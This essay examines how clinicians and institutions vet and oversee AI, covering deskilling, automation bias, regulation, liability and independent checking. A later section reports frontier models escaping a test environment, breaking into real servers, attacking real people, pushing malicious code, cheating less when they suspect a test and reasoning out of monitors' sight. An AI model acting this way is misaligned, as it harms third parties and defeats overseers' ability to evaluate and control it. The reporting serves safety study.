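Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023 at one Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI. They tracked detection rates over time in 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 matched patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI continued to improve when working without it. The others showed no significant change.

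An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal but notes that the study team included developers of the software and that none of the endoscopists were beginners. People may also improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether the better endoscopists would have improved even more without it.

A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, endoscopists found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and also more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. That may be true of adenomas, but it is hard to believe that distraction made experienced endoscopists miss half of the invasive cancers. It seems more likely that the patients examined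 without AI were sicker, despite the matching. If so, the study is also weaker evidence for its other findings, including whether unaided detection held up.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that includes serrated lesions but leaves out the smallest adenomas.

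| Endoscopists | What counted as a finding | Before AI | AI on | AI off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after AI access ended than before it began. For the experienced group, the margin of error makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a fall of about five percentage points is still possible.

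Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, which would have strengthened any effect on them, and that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. This explanation fits reduced effort much better than lost skill. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced ones clearly did benefit, but they were still learning. An average of about 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary progress in that time could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

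The Japanese and Norwegian results are evidence against lasting deskilling, while the Polish result suggests a quick drop in unaided performance, which AI may or may not have caused. All of these results could be right. None of the studies followed endoscopists who used AI for nearly every examination over many years, as many doctors presumably will.

### What patients gain while the AI is on

Endoscopists generally find more adenomas when they use AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which they found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Mori has asked whether such gains are partly an illusion, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*. If the endoscopists in the trials used AI on some days and had become careless on days without it, the trials would overstate AI's benefit.

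A large study makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gain. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes how the health service for US veterans gave AI devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the rest. The comparison facilities had not received the devices, so using them could not have made the endoscopists there careless.

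It is less clear whether patients get fewer cancers as a result. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, the extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and endoscopists found about as many advanced ones with AI as without. In a conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network, 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before. However, much else in colonoscopy could also have improved over that time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths.

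A patient could reasonably prefer an endoscopist who uses AI, even if using it has made the endoscopist a little worse at working without it. The loss of skill becomes a problem when the software is turned off or makes a mistake.

### Trainees and other specialties

There is much less evidence outside colonoscopy. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The mammography experiments on automation bias measured the software's immediate influence by comparing the same readers with and without AI over a few weeks. They did not measure the readers' abilities after years of use.

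The clearest experiments on never-skilling come from outside medicine. *Brainrot* summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. Debugging is closer to checking an AI's work than anything the colonoscopy studies measured, because it involves finding out why a program goes wrong. Trattner describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better than other students during practice but worse once the AI was taken away. A version of the AI that guided students through the problems largely avoided this.

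AI may even help trainees learn when it is used as a teacher. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with AI scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The trial was small, so it only suggests that never-skilling is avoidable. It also tested a short course designed for learning, whereas trainees on a busy ward use AI to get through the work.

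Teachers and hospitals could easily miss never-skilling. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help in the middle phase. Scores overestimated later performance without AI for people who had asked for help, and slightly underestimated it for those who hadn't. A hospital that assesses trainees only while they have AI could likewise overestimate how well they would do without it.

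### From finding disease to catching errors

The argument for delegated trust depends on doctors remaining able to catch the AI's errors. The colonoscopy studies measured what endoscopists found with the software off, not whether they could catch its errors. Writers on other specialties tend to assume that doctors who become worse at working unaided also become worse at catching errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* calls unaided competence "the very skill on which safe oversight depends". *Perineural invasion in solid tumors* warns that pathologists who rely on AI to look for cancer growing along nerves may become less able to identify its errors. Both concerns are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement.

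A hypothetical example shows how weak the connection can be. Suppose patients have 100 adenomas in total, of which the software marks 85 and misses 15. An endoscopist working without the software used to find 70 of the 100, including 9 of the 15 that the software misses. After some years of using the software, she finds only 56 without it, a fall of a fifth, similar to the fall in Poland.

| | Found unaided, of the 85 the AI marks | Found unaided, of the 15 the AI misses | Share of the AI's misses she can find |
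|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 61 | 9 | 60% |
| After, if she lost only what the AI marks | 47 | 9 | 60% |
| After, if she lost a fifth of each | 49 | 7 | 47% |
| After, if she lost all that the AI misses | 56 | 0 | 0% |

Her unaided detection rate would fall by the same amount in every case. In the first, she misses more of the growths that the software detects but still finds the ones it misses, so she is as good a safeguard as before. In the last, she no longer finds any of the growths that the software misses, so she is no safeguard. The first seems more likely than the last, because an endoscopist who uses AI gets used to having the obvious growths pointed out to her but still has to find the others herself. But nobody seems to have checked which adenomas the Polish endoscopists stopped finding.

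Any loss of skill would add to the effect of automation bias. In the British mammography experiment, automation bias cut the median reader's detection rate for cancers the software had missed from 71% to 39%. If deskilling lowered the 71% by a fifth, to about 57%, and the software's influence stayed the same, the 39% would fall to about 31%.

Catching other errors takes different skills. When the software marks a harmless fold, the endoscopist has to recognise that the fold is normal rather than search for anything. She may get plenty of practice at this, since half of the endoscopists surveyed in the veterans' study complained of too many false alerts. After years of using a product, she may also have learned where it tends to fail. Her catch rate could therefore rise while her unaided detection rate falls.

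Researchers would have to measure the catch rate directly to settle the matter. They could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year or more, then show both groups recordings of colonoscopies with the software's markings. The recordings would contain known adenomas that the software had missed and harmless spots that it had marked. Both groups would also watch some recordings without markings, to test whether the catch rate rises and falls with unaided detection. A second test after several weeks without AI would help show whether any loss was of skill or only of effort, because effort should recover sooner.

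Trattner's protocol for people who check factual claims has much of this structure, including random assignment, a delay and new material. It tests people without AI, so researchers would have to add a test in which participants check the AI's own answers. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 48% would take about 270 judgments of missed adenomas in each group, and more to allow for differences between endoscopists. If each endoscopist judged 40 recordings with missed adenomas, a few dozen endoscopists might be enough.

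## The institutions that vet AI on professionals' behalf

Few doctors could run a trial like that, or even test a new product properly on their own patients. They rely on other people's judgment of the software, much as their patients do. For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians about what would make them trust AI. A senior cancer nurse would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." A senior cardiologist first wanted proof that a tool worked safely on the hospital's own patients.

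An emergency doctor in his second year of practice liked the idea of AI as "a silent supervisor", though his patients would presumably expect him to check the AI's output. Some of the 22 clinicians interviewed had little or no experience with such tools, so the interviews are better evidence of what clinicians want from AI than of how they use it.

The nurse's attitude is reasonable if the hospital, or someone the hospital relies on, has good evidence that the tool works. Whether anyone has such evidence depends on what each institution checks.

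### What each institution checks

| Who checks | What they mainly check | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or certifier | Whether a product is safe and effective enough to sell for a stated use | Whether it works on a particular hospital's patients and machines |
| National advisory body | Whether the evidence of benefit justifies the cost | Whether hospitals set it up and use it properly |
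| Hospital AI committee | Whether it suits local patients, and whether it keeps working | Whether any one answer is right |
| Doctor | Whether the answer is right for this patient | Nearly everything above |

The US regulator, the FDA, has authorised about 1,600 AI devices (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Most used a route called 510(k), for products similar to one already on the market. Clearance by this route means roughly that the new product is as safe and effective as the older one. A product can be cleared this way without anyone having shown that patients do better with it.

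Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that a developer can also agree with the FDA on a plan for future updates and then make them without applying again. This suits software that changes often, but somebody at the hospital still has to check whether the new version works as well on local patients.

European certification has similar limits. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, compares it with drug approval. A doctor who doesn't know the details of a drug trial can still rely on the drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy. Berz argues that the standards for AI are too undeveloped to offer the same assurance. In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) partly makes up for this by assessing whether a product is clinically effective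 and worth its price.

That leaves much of the vetting to the hospital. Hashimoto and colleagues, writing for a society of American surgeons, recommend that every hospital set up a committee of clinicians, patients and AI experts to review such tools. They also suggest a chief health AI officer to track all the hospital's AI tools, monitor their performance and retire the bad ones. If each department buys its own software, nobody may have an overview of the risks.

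Many hospitals lack the money and expertise for this, as the surgeons concede. The best-known figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to have made these checks. The hospitals reported on themselves, and a brief look at one model might count as a check, so thorough testing was probably rarer. The share may have risen since, but in 2023 a clinician at a hospital that used these models would have been wrong about four times in ten to assume it had tested them locally.

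### Software that no regulator reviews

Some software that advises American clinicians doesn't legally count as a medical device, so the FDA does not review it before it goes on sale. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so mammography products still need the FDA's permission.

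The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption on 6 January 2026. The change lets more products reach the market without prior review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). The National Law Review adds that the agency did not ask for public comment first, and that its commissioner, Martin Makary, spoke of getting out of the way of tools that doctors find useful. On 7 January the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports.

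The rules for medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or produces images, are not yet settled. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess these devices before and after they go on sale. The paper proposes sorting them by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach on behalf of businesses that include device makers, but warns that badly judged rules could delay useful products.

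Hospitals also build their own software. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both treating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. A doctor who asks an ordinary chatbot about a patient is using a product that no regulator has evaluated for that purpose, as Hashimoto and colleagues point out.

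### Whether the approvals rest on each other

The FDA exempts this software on the assumption that the clinician can check its advice. But a clinician who thinks like the Jordanian nurse uses the software because an institution has vouched for it. If such a clinician uses an exempt product, the FDA is relying on the clinician, who is relying on the institution, and perhaps nobody has tested the product.

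One way to check how well an AI program has been vetted is to ask each party for its reasons and cross out every reason that relies only on someone else's approval. For example, a hospital might use an exempt program without testing it. The regulator exempted the program because doctors can review its advice, the hospital bought it because it was legally on sale and doctors would supervise it, and the doctors use it because the hospital bought it. Crossing out those reasons leaves only the developer's own tests, which perhaps no one else has read.

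Doctors have more reason to trust mammography software with FDA clearance, because the agency has at least looked at evidence about the product. They have even more reason if the hospital has also tested it on local patients. The arrangement is therefore circular for only some products, and a doctor can't tell which ones just from seeing the software on her screen.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, makes a related point about chains of AI agents that supervise one another. Everyone along the chain has to take a bare approval on trust and learns nothing from it, whereas anyone with the right knowledge can examine a reason. For instance, a clinic can't learn from "approved" how an AI tool performs on its scanners, but a clinic with the same scanner could draw its own conclusions from "missed 12 of 86 cancers on this model of scanner."

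Even a chain that includes evidence can fail if each party overestimates the other. A regulator might accept software that is wrong in 10% of cases because it expects doctors to catch 60% of the errors, which in the earlier example left 6.7% of final answers wrong. But if the approval reassures doctors so much that they catch only 30%, then 9.7% of final answers are wrong, almost as many as with the software alone. To avoid this, the regulator would have to know how doctors perform with the software when they believe it is approved.

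The condition about reviewing the basis for a recommendation is also weaker than it sounds. In the skin experiments, a doctor could have read all of GPT-4V's explanations without learning how the other model had reached its diagnosis.

### A legal duty to keep a human in charge

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. Berz notes that organisations using such a system must also monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Medical devices that need outside certification count as high-risk.

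As of late 2026, the duty does not yet apply to them. The Act originally had it start in August 2027 for AI in such devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028.

Article 14 even names automation bias as something the people in charge should remain aware of. That is better than ignoring the problem, but awareness is weak protection. The physicians in Pakistan still did worse when given wrong advice, even though they had taken a 20-hour AI course.

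Ben Green has made the strongest case against relying on such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. The rules then do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

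Lumbroso describes a case from Virginia that shows how human discretion can fail. Judges received a risk score to help them sentence people convicted of serious crimes, and were free to depart from it. They did so in racially patterned ways, so people of different races with the same score were treated differently. The rules did not require judges to explain these choices in a form that others could assess, and the pattern was discovered only when researchers later analysed many cases together.

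The natural reply to Green is that institutions can run tests that individual professionals can't. A radiologist would need years to notice that her software misses more cancers than it should, but a hospital can check before any patient depends on the software, by running it on thousands of old mammograms for which the hospital already knows who had cancer. Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight supports this reply, since they judge oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, and an institution can measure that.

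Green largely agrees. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can actually oversee it, and he wants the public to have a say. Knowles and Richards take a similar view, that public trust should rest on auditors with real powers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about rules that require a human but don't require evidence that the human helps. The same objection would apply to a hospital committee that gives approval without ever looking at local results as to a doctor who signs without reading.

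Institutions also need professionals to tell them what to test. An infectious disease specialist in Jordan worried that a model trained on American prescriptions would recommend the wrong antibiotics, because bacteria in Jordan resist different drugs. A pharmacist pointed out that many patients take herbal remedies and don't mention them, so the software can't warn of interactions. Neither could have measured how often these problems lead to bad advice, but a committee without such professionals might never have thought to check.

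### Who answers for following or overriding AI

When doctors check AI, they also consider what happens if they are wrong. The Jordanian cardiologist complained that he would have to justify himself if he overruled the AI and the patient did badly, but would still be responsible if the AI was wrong.

Berz examines the question in English law, where a doctor is negligent if she fails to act as a reasonable doctor would, whether or not her decision turns out to be right. She is usually not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. Suppose an AI system fails to flag a brain tumour, and the doctor therefore orders no further tests. If NICE has recommended the system for such patients, relying on it is reasonable on the face of it. But she may be negligent if she used the system for something it wasn't designed for, or ignored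 other signs of a tumour.

A doctor who overrides an AI system is not negligent merely because the system is more accurate than the average doctor, since it may not be more accurate than that particular doctor on that particular patient. Berz argues that a doctor should have to follow a system's advice, or explain why not, only if the system is lawful, suits the patient, is backed by a body such as NICE, and gives reasons she can interpret. Evidence that the system does badly on patients like hers would then be a good enough explanation, but vague unease would not.

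Hashimoto and colleagues write that in the United States the surgeon remains responsible for the decision, and that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty diagnostic software. Hospitals may also be liable for careless vetting, and developers for defects or missing warnings, though sales contracts can shift some of the developers' risk onto the hospital. Surveys of the public suggest that if a patient is harmed, a doctor who stuck to standard care against the AI's advice is no safer from blame than one who followed it.

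These rules could make doctors check less. If a hospital has endorsed a system, a doctor who accepts the system's answer has little to explain, while one who overrides it has to write down her reasons. That would discourage doctors from overriding correct answers, which matters most when the system is very accurate. But it would also discourage them from acting on a correct suspicion that they can't yet put into words.

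Berz proposes that doctors record how they reached a decision even when they accept the AI's output. English courts can hold missing records against the party that should have kept them. In one case, the court viewed an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements.

This would treat accepting and overriding alike, but it would take time. Radiologists in the PRAIM study typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged "normal". A note that took 30 seconds to write would almost triple that, so many radiologists would probably paste in the same sentence every time.

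The law can also influence whether hospitals test their software. If a hospital knows that a system is less reliable for one group, Berz thinks that its doctors may have to tell patients in that group. If nobody has tested the system on that group, there may be no such duty, which gives the hospital a reason not to test. Berz adds that it could be negligent to rely on a system for patients it hasn't been validated on. Courts would have to take that negligence rule seriously for it to outweigh the incentive not to test.

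### Outside evaluators of frontier AI

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, test their models and publish the results, but the public has little reason to take a company's word for the safety of its own product. Outside evaluators are supposed to act as intermediaries by providing a second opinion. Their position is much like that of the hospital committee, and they depend even more on the cooperation of the organisation they are checking.

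Two of the best known are METR, an American nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of a British government department. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests some of them before release. METR also investigates accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and it published a detailed report in August.

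Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself help a company find problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of its tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering records to share with METR, staff noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

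British taxpayers fund AISI. METR relies mainly on donations and says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This protects both from the most obvious conflict of interest, but access may matter more than money. Device makers pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, but a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't sell its device anyway. An AI company that dislikes an evaluator's report could offer less access next time, unless a law or contract prevents it.

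The company also decides what to do with the results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the report that Anthropic published with its newest models, which includes sections on METR's and AISI's findings. METR had separately estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that the new model had not crossed one of the company's risk thresholds for autonomous AI. METR had no power over that decision beyond supplying its estimate.

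Evaluators also make mistakes. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents took action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By the start of October, it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

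### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that showed how much evaluators depend on a company's staff. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. According to their joint letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise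 to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence that would settle it. A company needs some rules about what its staff share, since evaluators may see trade secrets and security weaknesses. But on either account, OpenAI wrote the rules, decided whether the researchers had broken them and chose the penalty. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. Even if the three broke a reasonable rule, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR.

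A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a step toward such a right. Companies that sign it commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

Compulsory testing also has problems. Few organisations have the skill to do it, and a company allowed to choose its evaluator could choose a lenient one. Green's worry applies here too, because a required test that reveals little could make a dangerous model look acceptable, and how much a test reveals depends partly on the model.

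### When a model suspects a test

Mammography software scores a patient's image the same way it scores one from a regulator's test set, but a frontier model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

AISI published new findings on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs in one test before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

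A model might suspect every time that it is being tested and still act as it would anywhere else, in which case the 96% figure would not be a problem. Evaluators therefore need to know how much this suspicion changes a model's behavior.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simple experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task that tempted the model to cheat, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The author did the work in a few days, picked the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments, and calls the results very tentative.

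These figures can still illustrate the problem. Suppose an evaluator runs a task ten times and sees no cheating. If the model cheats in 34% of runs, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.66¹⁰, or about 2%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the model cheats less often than that. Now suppose the model cheats in 34% of runs in ordinary use but only 7% when it suspects a test. If it suspects this one, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, and the evaluator learns very little from seeing them. She would need about 57 clean runs to be as confident as before. If the model never cheated when it suspected a test, no number of clean runs would be enough.

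In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic measures this awareness but says little about its effects. The company examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests of the model's behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

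A model's written reasoning may not reveal all of its suspicions. The Chinese report describes another of AISI's findings, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Such a model could presumably also work out that it is in a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

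After AISI's accident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people through the software they used. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

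Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Both Anthropic and AISI found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or had detected that they were being tested.

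## Ways to keep the check independent of the AI

Hospitals and other institutions decide when their professionals see an AI's answer, how long they have to check it and whether anyone measures how well they check it. These choices affect whether the check is independent of the AI. A check is independent if the professional's judgment would have been different if the evidence had been different, whatever the AI said.

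Suppose a radiologist accepts the software's "normal" tag on a mammogram that shows no cancer. Her check was independent if she would have called the patient back despite the same tag on a mammogram that did show cancer. If she would have accepted the tag either way, she was relying on the software rather than the images. She can be independent and still agree with the software most of the time, since good software will usually be right. Frequent disagreement doesn't prove independence, because a radiologist who overruled a random tenth of the tags would still be ignoring the images.

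Lumbroso proposes a similar test for work that people delegate to AI agents. Every important choice should come with a statement of what would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the choice was a rubber stamp. For example, a radiologist might write that she would have recalled the woman if a dense patch had been new since the last screening. A colleague could then check the earlier images.

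A check can be partly independent of the AI. In the British eye-tracking study, readers found far fewer of the cancers the software missed when they used it than when they didn't, but they still found some. Independence also doesn't guarantee a good check. Two readers who judge separately can still make correlated errors, and hiding the AI's answer won't help a doctor who can't recognise the disease.

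### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to protect a professional's judgment is to hide the AI's answer until she has recorded her own. This supports the claim that professionals judge independently of the AI, and also the claim that they use their judgment at all, because they can't simply accept an answer they haven't seen.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the researchers had it misidentify the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either. The researchers call these three designs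 "cognitive forcing".

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those using a design that forced them to think and 49% for those without AI. Forcing people to think also reduced the share who chose the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. The design recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Over all the meals, however, it made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), which suggests that people also ignored some good suggestions.

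The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants found these designs more complex, and people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. If a hospital let its doctors choose their favorite software, they could therefore pick the version that protects patients least.

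A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested the order in which physicians and AI work. It gave 70 American physicians up to six of the written cases that Goh and colleagues had used, along with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group of 43 physicians answered first and then gave the system the case and their answers. The other 27 saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. Both groups could then read a synthesis that showed where physician and AI agreed or disagreed and commented on each diagnosis.

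| Who answered | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% | |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The three-point gap between physicians who saw the AI's analysis first and those who answered first could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the AI was better at these cases than the physicians, and answering first made them hold on to worse answers. Physicians who answered first still gained from the AI overall, as their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

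Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, so their trial can't show which order helps physicians catch more of the AI's mistakes. This matters because a hospital might reasonably accept a slightly lower average score if physicians who answered first caught many more dangerous errors.

The AI's lack of independence was also a problem. The researchers had told it to disregard the physician's answers in its own analysis. But in a sample of 29 cases per group, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, and in only 3% when it hadn't. A physician who took this agreement as confirmation would partly be counting her own opinion twice. Software could avoid the problem by sending the AI only the case and showing both answers once both were complete.

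Answering first also helps only if the professional has an answer worth defending. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a study in which nine primary care physicians planned each patient's care before seeing an AI's advice. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist cases. The changes mostly helped, since adherence to evidence-based recommendations in the specialist cases doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. One physician also rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the need. Still, the physicians changed their plans more often in the specialist cases, where they were probably less able to tell good advice from bad.

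In breast screening, the radiologists' readings can stay separate from the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without knowing the AI's result. The AI was a third reader, and a high enough AI score sent an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. Three readings did better than conventional reading. The AI can't make radiologists careless about a particular image if they haven't seen its result, but the programme still has to pay two people to read every image.

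The German software hides its alerts at first but shows radiologists the tag "normal" from the start. A wrong tag is more dangerous than a wrong alert because it can lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer. Hiding the tag at first too would keep it from influencing her judgment, but the clinic would lose whatever time the tag saves.

### Measuring the checker

A professional who judges first may still judge badly, and her employer won't know unless somebody measures her accuracy. Measurement can test whether her competence extends to judging AI and whether it lasts. If the institution publishes the results, the public has a chance of finding out too.

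One method is to plant errors in the AI's answers. A clinic could take old mammograms of women who turned out to have cancer, label them with an AI answer of "normal" and mix them into the worklist. This is close to a direct test of independence, because the AI's answer stays the same while the evidence changes. The clinic would also need to include mammograms with AI answers known to be correct, to measure how often radiologists wrongly overrule the AI.

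Researchers have planted errors in many experiments on automation bias, but doing so as a routine check on doctors who work with AI seems to be only a proposal so far. To measure a catch rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points, a clinic needs about 92 planted errors. If it planted one error in every 50 examinations, a radiologist would have to read 4,600 examinations, which is about a year's work at the average pace of the German study. The clinic would also need a reliable way to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them. Radiologists who know about the planted errors may also look harder. That would be good for patients, but the measured catch rate would no longer apply if the clinic stopped planting errors.

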